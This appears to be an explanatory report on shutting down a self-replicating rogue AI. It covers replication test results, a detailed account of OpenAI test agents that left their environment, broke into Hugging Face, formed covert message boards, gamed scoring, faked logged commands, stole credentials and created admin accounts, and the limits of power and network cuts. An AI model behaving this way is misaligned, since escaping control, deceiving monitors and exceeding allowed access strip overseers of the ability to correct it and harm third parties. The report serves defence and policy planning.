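# Technical options for stopping a spreading rogue AI and their need for cross-border action

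## What it takes to stop an AI that is spreading

An AI system that escaped its operators' control could copy itself from computer to computer, as a computer worm does, and stopping it would then require stopping every copy. The company that built the system can end its programs, a company that rents out computers can close a customer's account, and a government can order a building's power cut or disconnect its country from the internet. But none of them can do much beyond its own machines or territory.

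*Loss of control* is a situation in which an AI system acts in ways its developers and users did not intend and cannot constrain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for an AI that disempowers humanity. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt AI development. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses the term for a failure of human oversight over an autonomous, general-purpose AI that leads to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. RAND's broader definition suits emergency planning better, since responders would have to act long before anyone could tell whether humanity was at risk of being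 disempowered.

A *rogue AI* is an AI system responsible for a loss of control. The term does not imply here that the system is conscious or hostile, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that catastrophic risk from AI requires neither. Computer worms have no motives either, but they still have to be removed from infected machines. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word as an anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and hides the real issues, which is fair if "rogue" suggests spite.

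An AI system is built around a trained *model*. The model's *weights* are the file of numbers that training produced, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. An *agent* is a model connected to tools that let it act over many steps, for example by running code or using websites. A *copy* is one running instance of a model on a machine. An agent can run commands on a distant server while its model runs only on the original machine, in which case switching off the model there stops the agent. If the weights have also been copied to the distant server and are running there, that copy will keep running after the original is switched off.

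### What a copy needs

A large model generally has to fit in the memory of AI chips to run at a useful speed. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers in the weights file), stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). A single server with eight 141 GB chips has 1,128 GB of memory, which is enough to hold the model and leaves 128 GB for the text it is working on. Operators often compress weights to half a byte per parameter, which lowers quality somewhat. The model then takes up 500 GB and fits on four of these chips.

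Smaller models need far less hardware. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran a 122-billion-parameter model, with weights of about 119 GB, on two 80 GB chips. They ran a 27-billion-parameter model on one.

Barnett and Scher estimate that training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, takes many thousands of advanced chips, and those chips have to work together over fast connections. A site with 16,000 chips has as many as 2,000 eight-chip servers, each able to hold its own copy of the trillion-parameter model. A company or university with one such server could run the model but not train it. Places able to run a model therefore far outnumber places able to train one, so a government that watches only the large training sites would miss most of the places where a copy could run. *The Closing Window* (2026),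 a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, judges it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model would fit on a cluster of chips that no authority monitors.

Besides memory, a copy needs a machine that stays on and that nobody reclaims. Renting one usually requires a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity. According to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian report that relays the technology site TechCrunch, researchers still regard finding and paying for lasting access to servers as a serious obstacle.

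### Where the copies are

How hard the job is depends mostly on where the copies run.

If a rogue AI's copies run only on the developer's machines, the developer's staff can stop them. According to Albeu, engineers have limited the consequences of incidents so far by switching the models off, including in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. But Matthew Gray of MIRI told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely in an environment already built for running powerful models. An AI company's own data centres are such an environment, so a developer might have to search them for copies it did not start.

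If an AI has copied itself to a few rented data centres, stopping it requires help from other companies and perhaps other governments. A data centre's owner can disconnect a server or cut its power, but someone has to tell the owner which server, and an owner abroad is subject to another state's law. This coordination is harder than the shutdown itself, which *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) calls relatively straightforward as long as the AI has not left data centres.

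They are much less sure about copies spread over many machines in many countries, especially personal computers, and say it is unclear whether shutting down such a system is technically possible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, adds an institutional reason. It describes "rogue replication" as a self-sustaining population of agents that outlives its original task, and points out that no existing authority could call together all the parties whose systems the population uses. Each owner can clean up its own machines but cannot compel other owners to do the same. This remains hypothetical. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts the events of 2026 and finds that AI agents have broken out of their confines and into other people's systems, but have not fully escaped.

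### The work of stopping it

Stopping a spreading AI requires finding its copies. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing the network addresses from which a rogue AI acts and using tools that recognise AI-written text, but they concede that the search could prove effectively impossible. An AI that copies itself leaves traces, such as very large file transfers and unusual activity on AI chips. These can be hard to distinguish from the activity of ordinary AI businesses, which routinely move large models and start up servers. Copies can also multiply before anyone notices them. In the experiments of Air and colleagues, one replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median organisation needs 10 days to notice an intrusion, according to a figure they cite from the security company Mandiant.

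Responders also have to prevent new copies, or they will never finish finding them all. Barnett and colleagues propose that cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms check more strictly who their customers are, that software owners repair weaknesses before an AI finds them, and that governments ask the public not to help a rogue AI. These measures work far better if they are in place before an AI starts spreading. Strict identity checks in one country also do little if a provider in another country doesn't check.

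To stop copies that are already running, responders have to end the program, cut the machine's power or destroy the machine. If they know where the machine is, they can start with the mildest step and escalate. Otherwise, the remaining ideas affect whole regions, such as shutting down parts of the electricity grid.

Stored copies of an AI's weights can remain after the running copies are shut down. A weights file does nothing until someone or something starts it, so a lack of network activity does not prove that every copy is gone. According to *The Closing Window*, authorities might still stop the spread in the favourable case where only a limited group has received dangerous weights, but it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy. With an *open-weight* model, which the developer offers for anyone to download, there is no clear point at which removal is complete.

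Meanwhile, hospitals, power grids and payment systems have to keep working, which conflicts with the other tasks. Cutting a region off the internet stops copies of the AI from crossing its border, but it also cuts off the people outside who are tracing copies inside, and every service that relies on a data centre across the border. Barnett and colleagues want fail-safes built into critical systems in advance, so that a failure in one does not spread to the next.

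Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

### How the internet is joined together

Several of these tasks involve cutting connections, and the effect of a cut depends on how the internet is structured. The internet consists of tens of thousands of independent networks that carry one another's traffic. These networks belong to internet providers, universities, cloud companies, governments and others, and no one runs all of them.

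Suppose a server in Finland sends data to a server in India. The Indian network announces to its neighbours, through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which blocks of numerical addresses it can deliver to. Each neighbour adds its own number to the announcement and passes it on, so distant networks receive a list of the networks along the route. The Finnish network picks one of the available routes and sends the data to the next network along it, which does the same. If the Indian network withdraws its announcement and no other network offers a route, the Indian server soon becomes unreachable but keeps running.

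Each network's operator decides which routes to announce and which announcements to accept. A government can order the networks under its jurisdiction to withdraw or ignore a route, but it can only ask other networks to do so.

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. People and most software rely on it, but a program that already has the address can connect without the name. Deleting a name therefore makes a machine harder to find but does not disconnect it.

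Networks also have to connect physically. Many do so at internet exchanges, where they exchange traffic through shared equipment, and large networks also have private links. Fibre-optic cables join these sites over land and, between continents, along the sea floor. If one exchange or cable fails, traffic moves to other routes where they exist, which makes the internet more reliable but also makes traffic harder to stop on purpose.

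Cutting the connection at any of these places can keep a model's weights from reaching new machines. Even on an open link, transferring a terabyte takes minutes to days. But a cut does not stop a copy that has already arrived. In experiments by Air and colleagues, the replicas needed nothing from outside once the transfer was complete.

### How far AI systems can replicate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the longest series of measurements of self-replication. Its test suite, RepliBench, splits self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting model weights out, copying a model onto new compute (the chips and machines that run it), and staying there for long periods. The first round tested five frontier models and found no credible threat. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers 11 of the suite's 20 evaluations.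 On these, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%.

AISI still judged success under real conditions unlikely. The models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and compute, and struggled to install themselves and keep their access. A real attempt would also have to complete every step in order without being detected. If a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to do so without being prompted.

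In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the American group Palisade Research ran the first test that combined a break-in with a full copy of a model. In more than a thousand runs, they told AI agents to break into servers they had deliberately left vulnerable and install a working model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 0% and GPT-5.4 in 33%.

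These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time and succeeded in about 15% of all its runs. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so instead of copying themselves they installed an open-weight model from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The Qwen models copied themselves, and the best of them succeeded in 33% of the attempts it did not refuse.

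In one run, a Qwen model copied itself from a machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. Each copy launched the next, without human help after the first instruction. The researchers then ended the experiment, with copies in four jurisdictions.

The researchers had, however, supplied the machines, given each copy the next target's address and left out the defences that a real company would have. They think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, exploitable servers with suitable chips, which they did not test. A critic in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* compared the test environments to soft jelly. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals who use such agents than about agents acting by themselves. Criminal use would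 change who is to blame, but it would change the clean-up less because responders would face the same copies on the same machines.

A spreading AI may be able to get around the shortage of suitable servers by using household devices. In experiments Anthropic published on 12 October 2026, models under 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps of replication on devices such as smart ovens and television boxes but struggled to complete the sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. The open-weight Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in tests that the researchers had simplified by removing some security steps. A nine-billion-parameter model ran on eight of nine types of hardware, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*.

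Anthropic expects such spread to be slow, with each doubling taking days. Even at three days per doubling, one copy would become about a thousand in a month, and the owners who would have to act would be households, possibly in many countries. Anthropic also projects that small models will replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. This projection extends a trend from simplified tests, and the company stresses that it has not shown a rogue AI spreading across real homes. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a stronger claim in September. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines, IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports. The replication tests don't support a claim that strong. Models completed the whole sequence against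 targets that researchers had made easy, and the tests don't establish how the same models would fare against defended ones.

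## How the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were stopped

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Hugging Face shut them out of its systems on 13 July. OpenAI kept running agents in the same test for six more days, until 19 July, when it began to stop them for a reason other than the break-in. It found out only the next day that its agents had probably carried out the attack.

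### How the attack ended

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the limits of its models' abilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal service, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

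The attack began on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines, according to OpenAI's technical incident report of August 2026. Hugging Face says it detected the attack with software that uses a language model to sort security signals (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Staff then closed the weaknesses the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The agents' last action that staff could recover took place at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to Hugging Face's timeline as quoted by the link blogger skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

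Hugging Face did all this without knowing who was attacking. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had informed law enforcement but still could not name the model responsible. Its investigators had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked their requests because they contained real attack code. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have such a model ready before an incident, since they otherwise depend on what another company's filters allow.

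OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement, on 21 July, that Hugging Face had "detected and stopped the activity on their infrastructure". That is accurate, but the attack had weakened before Hugging Face ended it. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the central coordinators that METR had identified. METR doesn't know why. The remaining agents were still copying source code early on 13 July. It's therefore unclear whether Hugging Face could have expelled the full group of 700 as quickly.

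### How OpenAI found its own agents

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the activity. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access it should not have had. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

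On 4 July, the agents overloaded the service that held their messages. The next day, OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. But the leaders handling the incident did not understand what the board was for, and they let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board within a day.

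OpenAI had trained the model that drove the attack during a period when agents could use the first message board, and it later found that training had reinforced this kind of unauthorised communication. Deleting the messages did not change the model's weights, which probably helps to explain why the repair failed so fast.

After Hugging Face cut them off, agents went further into OpenAI's own research systems. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, took full control of one underlying machine and created an administrator account for themselves.

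Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected this with Hugging Face. OpenAI had contacted the company on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face again to ask it to cancel Hugging Face credentials that responders had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack, according to OpenAI's talk at a security conference, as recounted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account that OpenAI had found.

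That was nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face made it public. Each company had part of the evidence, and they combined it only because one of them made a routine request about passwords.

### Ten days to shut down one model

OpenAI blocked all new ExploitGym runs by 20 July. On the same day it removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 stores used for messages and cut most of the test environment's network access.

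Stopping every use of the model took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model's family and locked away the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and running of the model and of others derived from it. It then found another *checkpoint*, a version of the weights saved during training, still in light use, and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI had full authority over its own machines and still needed ten days from the first shutdown to the last. Responders looking for copies on machines with many owners would probably need longer.

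The evidence for this part of the account comes mostly from OpenAI itself. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but it limited METR's investigation to the period ending 13 July and excluded its own investigation and repairs from METR's scope.

Stopping an agent also leaves its work in place. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found code and a stolen signing key that the earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access. METR describes agents setting up small automatic programs to send information to the message board after the agents had finished. Responders therefore also have to find what a stopped agent stored and cancel the keys it copied, or the next agent can use them.

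### Where the models were running

The agents ran their own code on other companies' machines, but the models apparently stayed on OpenAI's. On Hugging Face's servers, the agents installed a short script that checked for new commands every five seconds. They also took over a customer's workspace at the cloud company Modal and routed traffic through it. When the script started, it automatically sent back details of the machine and temporary credentials, then waited for commands. Without a model at OpenAI to write more commands, the script would have kept checking but received none.

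OpenAI's account of the response lists credentials, accounts and stored files outside the company, but no stolen weights and no model running elsewhere. This omission is weaker evidence than an explicit finding that no weights left the company, but it fits the course of the attack. Activity at Hugging Face dropped when many runs ended at OpenAI on 12 July, whereas independent copies running elsewhere could have continued the attack.

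The developer had therefore lost control of the agents but could still switch everything off once it knew it had to. The episode is good evidence of how slowly a developer may notice and how hard it can be to trace agents to their owner, but it offers almost no evidence about removing copies from machines the developer doesn't control.

The agents also did little to resist. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The agents sought access and persistence to cheat on a test. An AI trying to survive a shutdown would have had more reason to copy its weights, and some agents had administrator access to OpenAI's research systems for part of 19 July.

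Even in this favourable case, OpenAI could not finish the clean-up alone. By late July, it had identified four accounts on four outside services that its models had used during the attack. The models had used one to relay and stage data and another for storage. OpenAI could switch off its models, but it had to notify the owners of these services and rely on them for any changes it could not make itself.

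### When the affected system is abroad

OpenAI and Hugging Face are both headquartered in the United States, and they established the connection within a day of comparing evidence. A case involving Australia took far longer. OpenAI's agents gained access to the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September.

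In the Australian case, the notice came 84 days after the access. The discovery took 44 to 74 of those days, depending on its date in August, and the notice took the other 10 to 40. Hugging Face, by contrast, heard from OpenAI on the day OpenAI made the connection. Even a 10-day gap between discovery and notice, the shortest possible in the Australian case, would let a spreading AI multiply tenfold if its copies doubled every three days.

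Notice also depends on how a government interprets the event. The security expert Schneier (2026) writes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the same attack "would be an international crisis" if the model belonged to a Chinese company. Hugging Face could not identify the model for a week after stopping the attack. If the victim had been a state agency, officials would have spent that week deciding how to respond without knowing whether the intrusion came from a foreign government, a criminal or a badly run test.

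Anthropic also found such cases late. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Axios reports that Meta's models also broke into real systems during testing.

### OpenAI's new shutdown procedures

OpenAI has since changed the rule for stopping an experiment. Other AI models now monitor a model's actions and its *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before it acts. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, can use tools during training or testing. When a monitor flags something, the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If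 the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

If this works as planned, a serious alert will lead to a pause within about an hour, compared with more than five and a half hours on 19 July. The new burden of proof may matter more than the time limit. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to the test but let it run because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need positive evidence that the alert was false to let the test continue.

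People still decide whether to stop a test, but OpenAI wants to automate that too. It is working on a system that would end a test if nobody responded to the alert, and on tools that would halt every test of a certain type across the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the end goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that the company told two members of Congress its engineers were still developing the capability at the start of September.

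OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That's plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI used hindsight from this incident to make its monitors better at catching the behaviour involved, so they may do worse on an attack that looks different from July's.

A shutdown triggered by monitoring also depends on records that agents can't alter. METR found that about 7% of the agents whose transcripts it examined had faked entries, showing one command while the machine ran another. These were small tests, and the agents meant to fool the automatic scorer, not human investigators. They didn't alter their reasoning, so a monitor could have used it as evidence. Still, the same technique could hide actions from a monitor, and METR could not rule out that it had missed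 subtler cases.

The shutdown system would also need protection. On 19 July, agents read secrets that included credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which had raised the alarm. An automatic shutdown has to run somewhere that credentials stolen from the research systems don't work, or agents might be able to disable it before it stops them.

There is a good case for automating this step before any of the more drastic ones. A false alarm would interrupt an experiment and waste the developer's time and money, but it wouldn't cut off a hospital or a bank. However, OpenAI can only do this to programs on machines it controls.

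## Cutting power and network links to a data centre

If an AI is running on machines that its developer doesn't control, somebody else has to stop it, and the usual suggestion is to cut the power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do this quickly within the law. It treats a power cut as the last of six steps.

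### Six steps, from monitoring to the grid

The steps escalate, and cutting power comes last because it is the least precise and most disruptive. A *credential* (step two) is a password, key or token that lets its holder into a system. A *transit provider* (step five) is a network that sells others a connection to the rest of the internet.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the AI | Developer, or the company using the model | The AI conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
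| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI holds credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Compel others to disconnect the facility from the network | Transit providers, internet exchanges, building operator | Many private parties have to act, one missed link is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
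| 6. Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the AI uses machines outside US jurisdiction |

OpenAI's response to the July attack stayed within the first three steps, because the model ran on its own machines.

According to Colgan and colleagues, a power cut becomes relevant if the developer won't act, can't act, has had its own credentials and monitoring turned against it, or can't agree in time that the situation is serious enough. A capable AI could cause all of these failures by deceiving or threatening the people who would order a shutdown, or by feeding them false records. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that the failures are independent and so very unlikely to happen together.

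The worked example uses a moderately dangerous system because officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilisation were under threat. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed frontier model and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. It runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a *colocation* data centre, where many customers keep their servers. The licence gives the model's developer no control over the agent or its hardware, so the developer can't shut the agent down.

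Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a complete list to cancel. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the defenders. Meanwhile, it sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

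The building's operator could still switch off the servers, but it might worry about breaking its contract, or doubt a stranger's claim about what a customer's machines are doing. Colgan and colleagues think that if private firms don't act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) reports that US grid rules make no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial facility. A court might eventually order a disconnection, but by then the agent might have copied itself elsewhere.

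The analysis covers only agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves on other machines. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power would probably fail against an agent that could. This is a demanding assumption for their own example, because an agent with several weeks, access to hundreds of organisations and a source of money would have had a good chance to set up a second copy. A power cut therefore helps most against an AI that is dangerous enough to justify it but hasn't yet copied itself elsewhere.

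### Finding the right building

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut power could fail, including difficulty physically locating the AI, backup power at the site, and uncertainty about the law and the institutions that would have to act.

Investigators would usually start with a network address. Public registries show which network holds an address, and that network's records may show which customer was using it. If the customer is a cloud company, it has to look up which machine used the address and which building that machine is in. But the address may belong only to the last machine in a chain, as it did when OpenAI's agents routed traffic through Modal in July. Cutting power to Modal's servers would have removed a relay but left the model running.

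An AI may also run in more than one building. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that very powerful AI systems run across multiple computers, so there is "no single plug to pull".

Barnett and colleagues argue that authorities have to know where AI chips are before they can inspect them or shut them down. In 2025, the researchers graded the technology for locating chips and found no technological hurdle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors or regularly inspecting data centres. Moving the chips into a small number of registered data centres would take significant effort. Chips that verify their own location got the lowest grade, which is for technology without even working prototypes.

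Responders could use a register of chips to list the buildings to check, but not to identify which one was running the rogue AI. Someone would have to look at what the machines were doing, and Barnett and colleagues also gave software for monitoring AI workloads the lowest grade. They want international tracking of AI hardware to begin soon because delay will make it harder. Until it exists, a government that has traced an AI to a foreign network may not know whether the building holds a few suitable servers or thousands.

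### What happens when grid power fails

A data centre keeps running when the grid fails. Its servers draw power through an *uninterruptible power supply*, which switches to batteries as soon as the voltage drops. The batteries typically last 5 to 15 minutes at full load, which is more than enough time for diesel generators to take over, usually in under a minute. Instead of batteries, some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel that keeps a generator turning while a clutch connects a diesel engine, as NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability standards for the grid.

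Operators commonly store enough diesel for a day or two, and lorries can bring more. A site that draws 100 megawatts (MW) would burn very roughly 600,000 litres a day, or about 20 tanker loads. Police could therefore shut the site down by blocking deliveries, but the AI could keep running until the stored diesel ran out.

Even that limit doesn't apply to a site with its own power plant on a gas pipeline. AI companies are building such plants because they can't get grid connections fast enough. Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. Some of this equipment is meant only as "bridge power", which RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* describes as generators that supply a site until it gets full grid service. While a site runs on its own gas,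 an order to the electricity utility wouldn't cut its power, and responders would need the gas supplier or the plant's staff to do it.

Colgan and colleagues describe two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, where data centres are very concentrated, has had at least three such events since 2024.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, surge-protection equipment failed on a high-voltage line, causing six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. Data centres drawing about 1,500 MW, 60 of them according to DatacenterDynamics, switched to backup power. NERC found that the data centres' own controls had disconnected all of them, not the utility's equipment. In many cases this was because the controls disconnect a data centre from the grid after about three voltage dips in a minute. It then stays on backup power until someone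 reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours.

A larger event followed at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure put another line out of service. Data centres drawing about 3,800 MW disconnected from the grid in two waves, according to PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States. The first wave raised the voltage, which caused the second. PJM also recorded an event of about 1,500 MW on 17 February 2025.

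Very little changed inside the buildings during these events. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that a facility in this situation "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". Nobody was trying to stop the machines, and the longest reported outage lasted hours rather than days, but the events are still strong evidence that cutting the grid connection alone won't stop an AI in the first hours.

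The events also suggest that the grid could cope with deliberately disconnecting one site. When a large customer disconnects, power plants briefly produce too much electricity, and voltage and frequency rise. In July 2026, PJM restored the required balance within nine minutes of losing a load equal to 38 sites of 100 MW each. Disconnecting all of a region's data centres at once would be riskier, especially if they later reconnected together without a plan.

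US authorities already have a fast procedure for taking data centres off the grid, but it is meant to keep them running on backup generators. In January 2026, the energy secretary began issuing emergency orders that let grid operators make data centres switch to these generators when electricity is short. Spotlight PA (2026), a Pennsylvania news organisation, reports that the grid operator PJM warned data centres in early July to be ready to switch within 15 minutes. Neither PJM nor SPP, the other operator with this permission, had yet used it.

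Cutting the grid supply to a data centre with working backup power won't stop it unless someone also disconnects the batteries and stops the generators. That someone is generally the operator's staff, or technicians whom the police bring into the building. But people with that access can switch off the servers directly, without the utility's help. This is why Colgan and colleagues call a cut from the grid "at best a weak backstop".

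Barnett and colleagues call such a shutdown relatively straightforward, meaning that it is technically easy for a cooperative operator who knows which servers to switch off. Colgan and colleagues are concerned with an operator who refuses to act or can't, and with how long a government would need to force a shutdown.

### Cutting every network link

Network isolation leaves the AI running but prevents it from acting outside the building. It also preserves evidence in the computers' working memory, which a power cut would erase.

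Isolation is difficult because operators build data centres to survive the loss of a connection. A large facility typically buys transit from several providers. It may also exchange traffic at internet exchanges and have private fibre to business partners and its owner's other data centres. If one transit provider stops carrying its traffic, BGP usually finds another route within seconds or minutes, so an order to that provider alone would do little to isolate the AI.

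If responders cut nine out of ten links but miss one that carries a gigabit per second, a trillion-parameter model compressed to 500 GB could leave through it in a little over an hour. Stolen passwords and commands to programs elsewhere are much smaller and would get through almost at once. The missed link might be a mobile modem that technicians use when the main network fails, a satellite terminal that a customer installed, or a private line to the owner's other data centres. The private line would be the worst of these, because those data centres are full of chips that could run the model.

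Colgan and colleagues expect that forcing a disconnection would require many private companies to act, under legal powers that nobody has tested for this purpose. Disconnection is simplest inside the data centre. In a colocation data centre, the carriers' cables usually meet the customers' cables in one or a few rooms, where the operator can unplug a single customer. Transit providers outside the building would find it harder to separate that customer from the others. If they cut off the whole building, they might disconnect a hospital's records along with the AI.

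The operator is therefore the most useful contact for cutting both power and network links. Responders may be able to reach a willing operator with a phone call. Without the operator's help, they have to identify every outside company with a link to the building and get each one to act.

Responders who plan to cut both the network and the power should cut the network first. The routers in a data centre run on the same backup supply as the servers, so cutting the power from outside leaves the AI connected and alerts it to the attempt to stop it. Batteries alone can run a site for roughly ten minutes, and in that time a 10-gigabit link can move 750 GB, which is enough for the whole compressed model.

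Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, also treats network measures as less severe than power cuts. He divides responses to a hostile AI into three classes and puts network shutdowns and denying the AI the use of computing facilities in the middle one. Shutting down power infrastructure is in the most severe class, where a government would accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. He is describing regional and national measures, so his warning about damage applies much less to a single building.

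His distinction between containing an AI and removing it does apply to a single data centre. He argues that responders who lift containment before removing the threat end up back where they started. A server that loses power still has the model's weights on its disks, and many servers restart their programs automatically when power returns. Before anyone reconnects the site, someone has to erase or remove those disks and check the other machines the AI could reach.

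### When the server is in another country

Colgan and colleagues deal only with US authority, but their table lists access to machines outside US jurisdiction as one reason a grid cut could fail. Gruetzemacher also leaves geopolitics out of his framework, but he says that dealing with an entrenched AI would require either coordination between states or violating other states' sovereignty.

Suppose US investigators trace a copy of the AI to a server in Finland, and the company running the server has no American presence. A US court has no practical way to make that company switch it off. The formal route is *mutual legal assistance*, in which one state asks another to use its legal powers in a criminal case. The US justice department sends a request to its Finnish counterpart. Finnish officials check that the request complies with the treaty and Finnish law, and a Finnish authority then carries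 it out, for example by searching the premises and seizing the server.

States designed this process to collect evidence for trials, and it is slow. In 2014, the committee that represents the parties to the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, found that responses typically took 6 to 24 months. Requests can move much faster if both governments treat them as urgent, but the process doesn't guarantee any particular speed. It is also poorly suited to a rogue AI, because a request normally concerns a crime, and many states will act only if the conduct is a crime in both countries. Breaking into computers usually qualifies, but investigators may struggle to name a person who intended the break-in.

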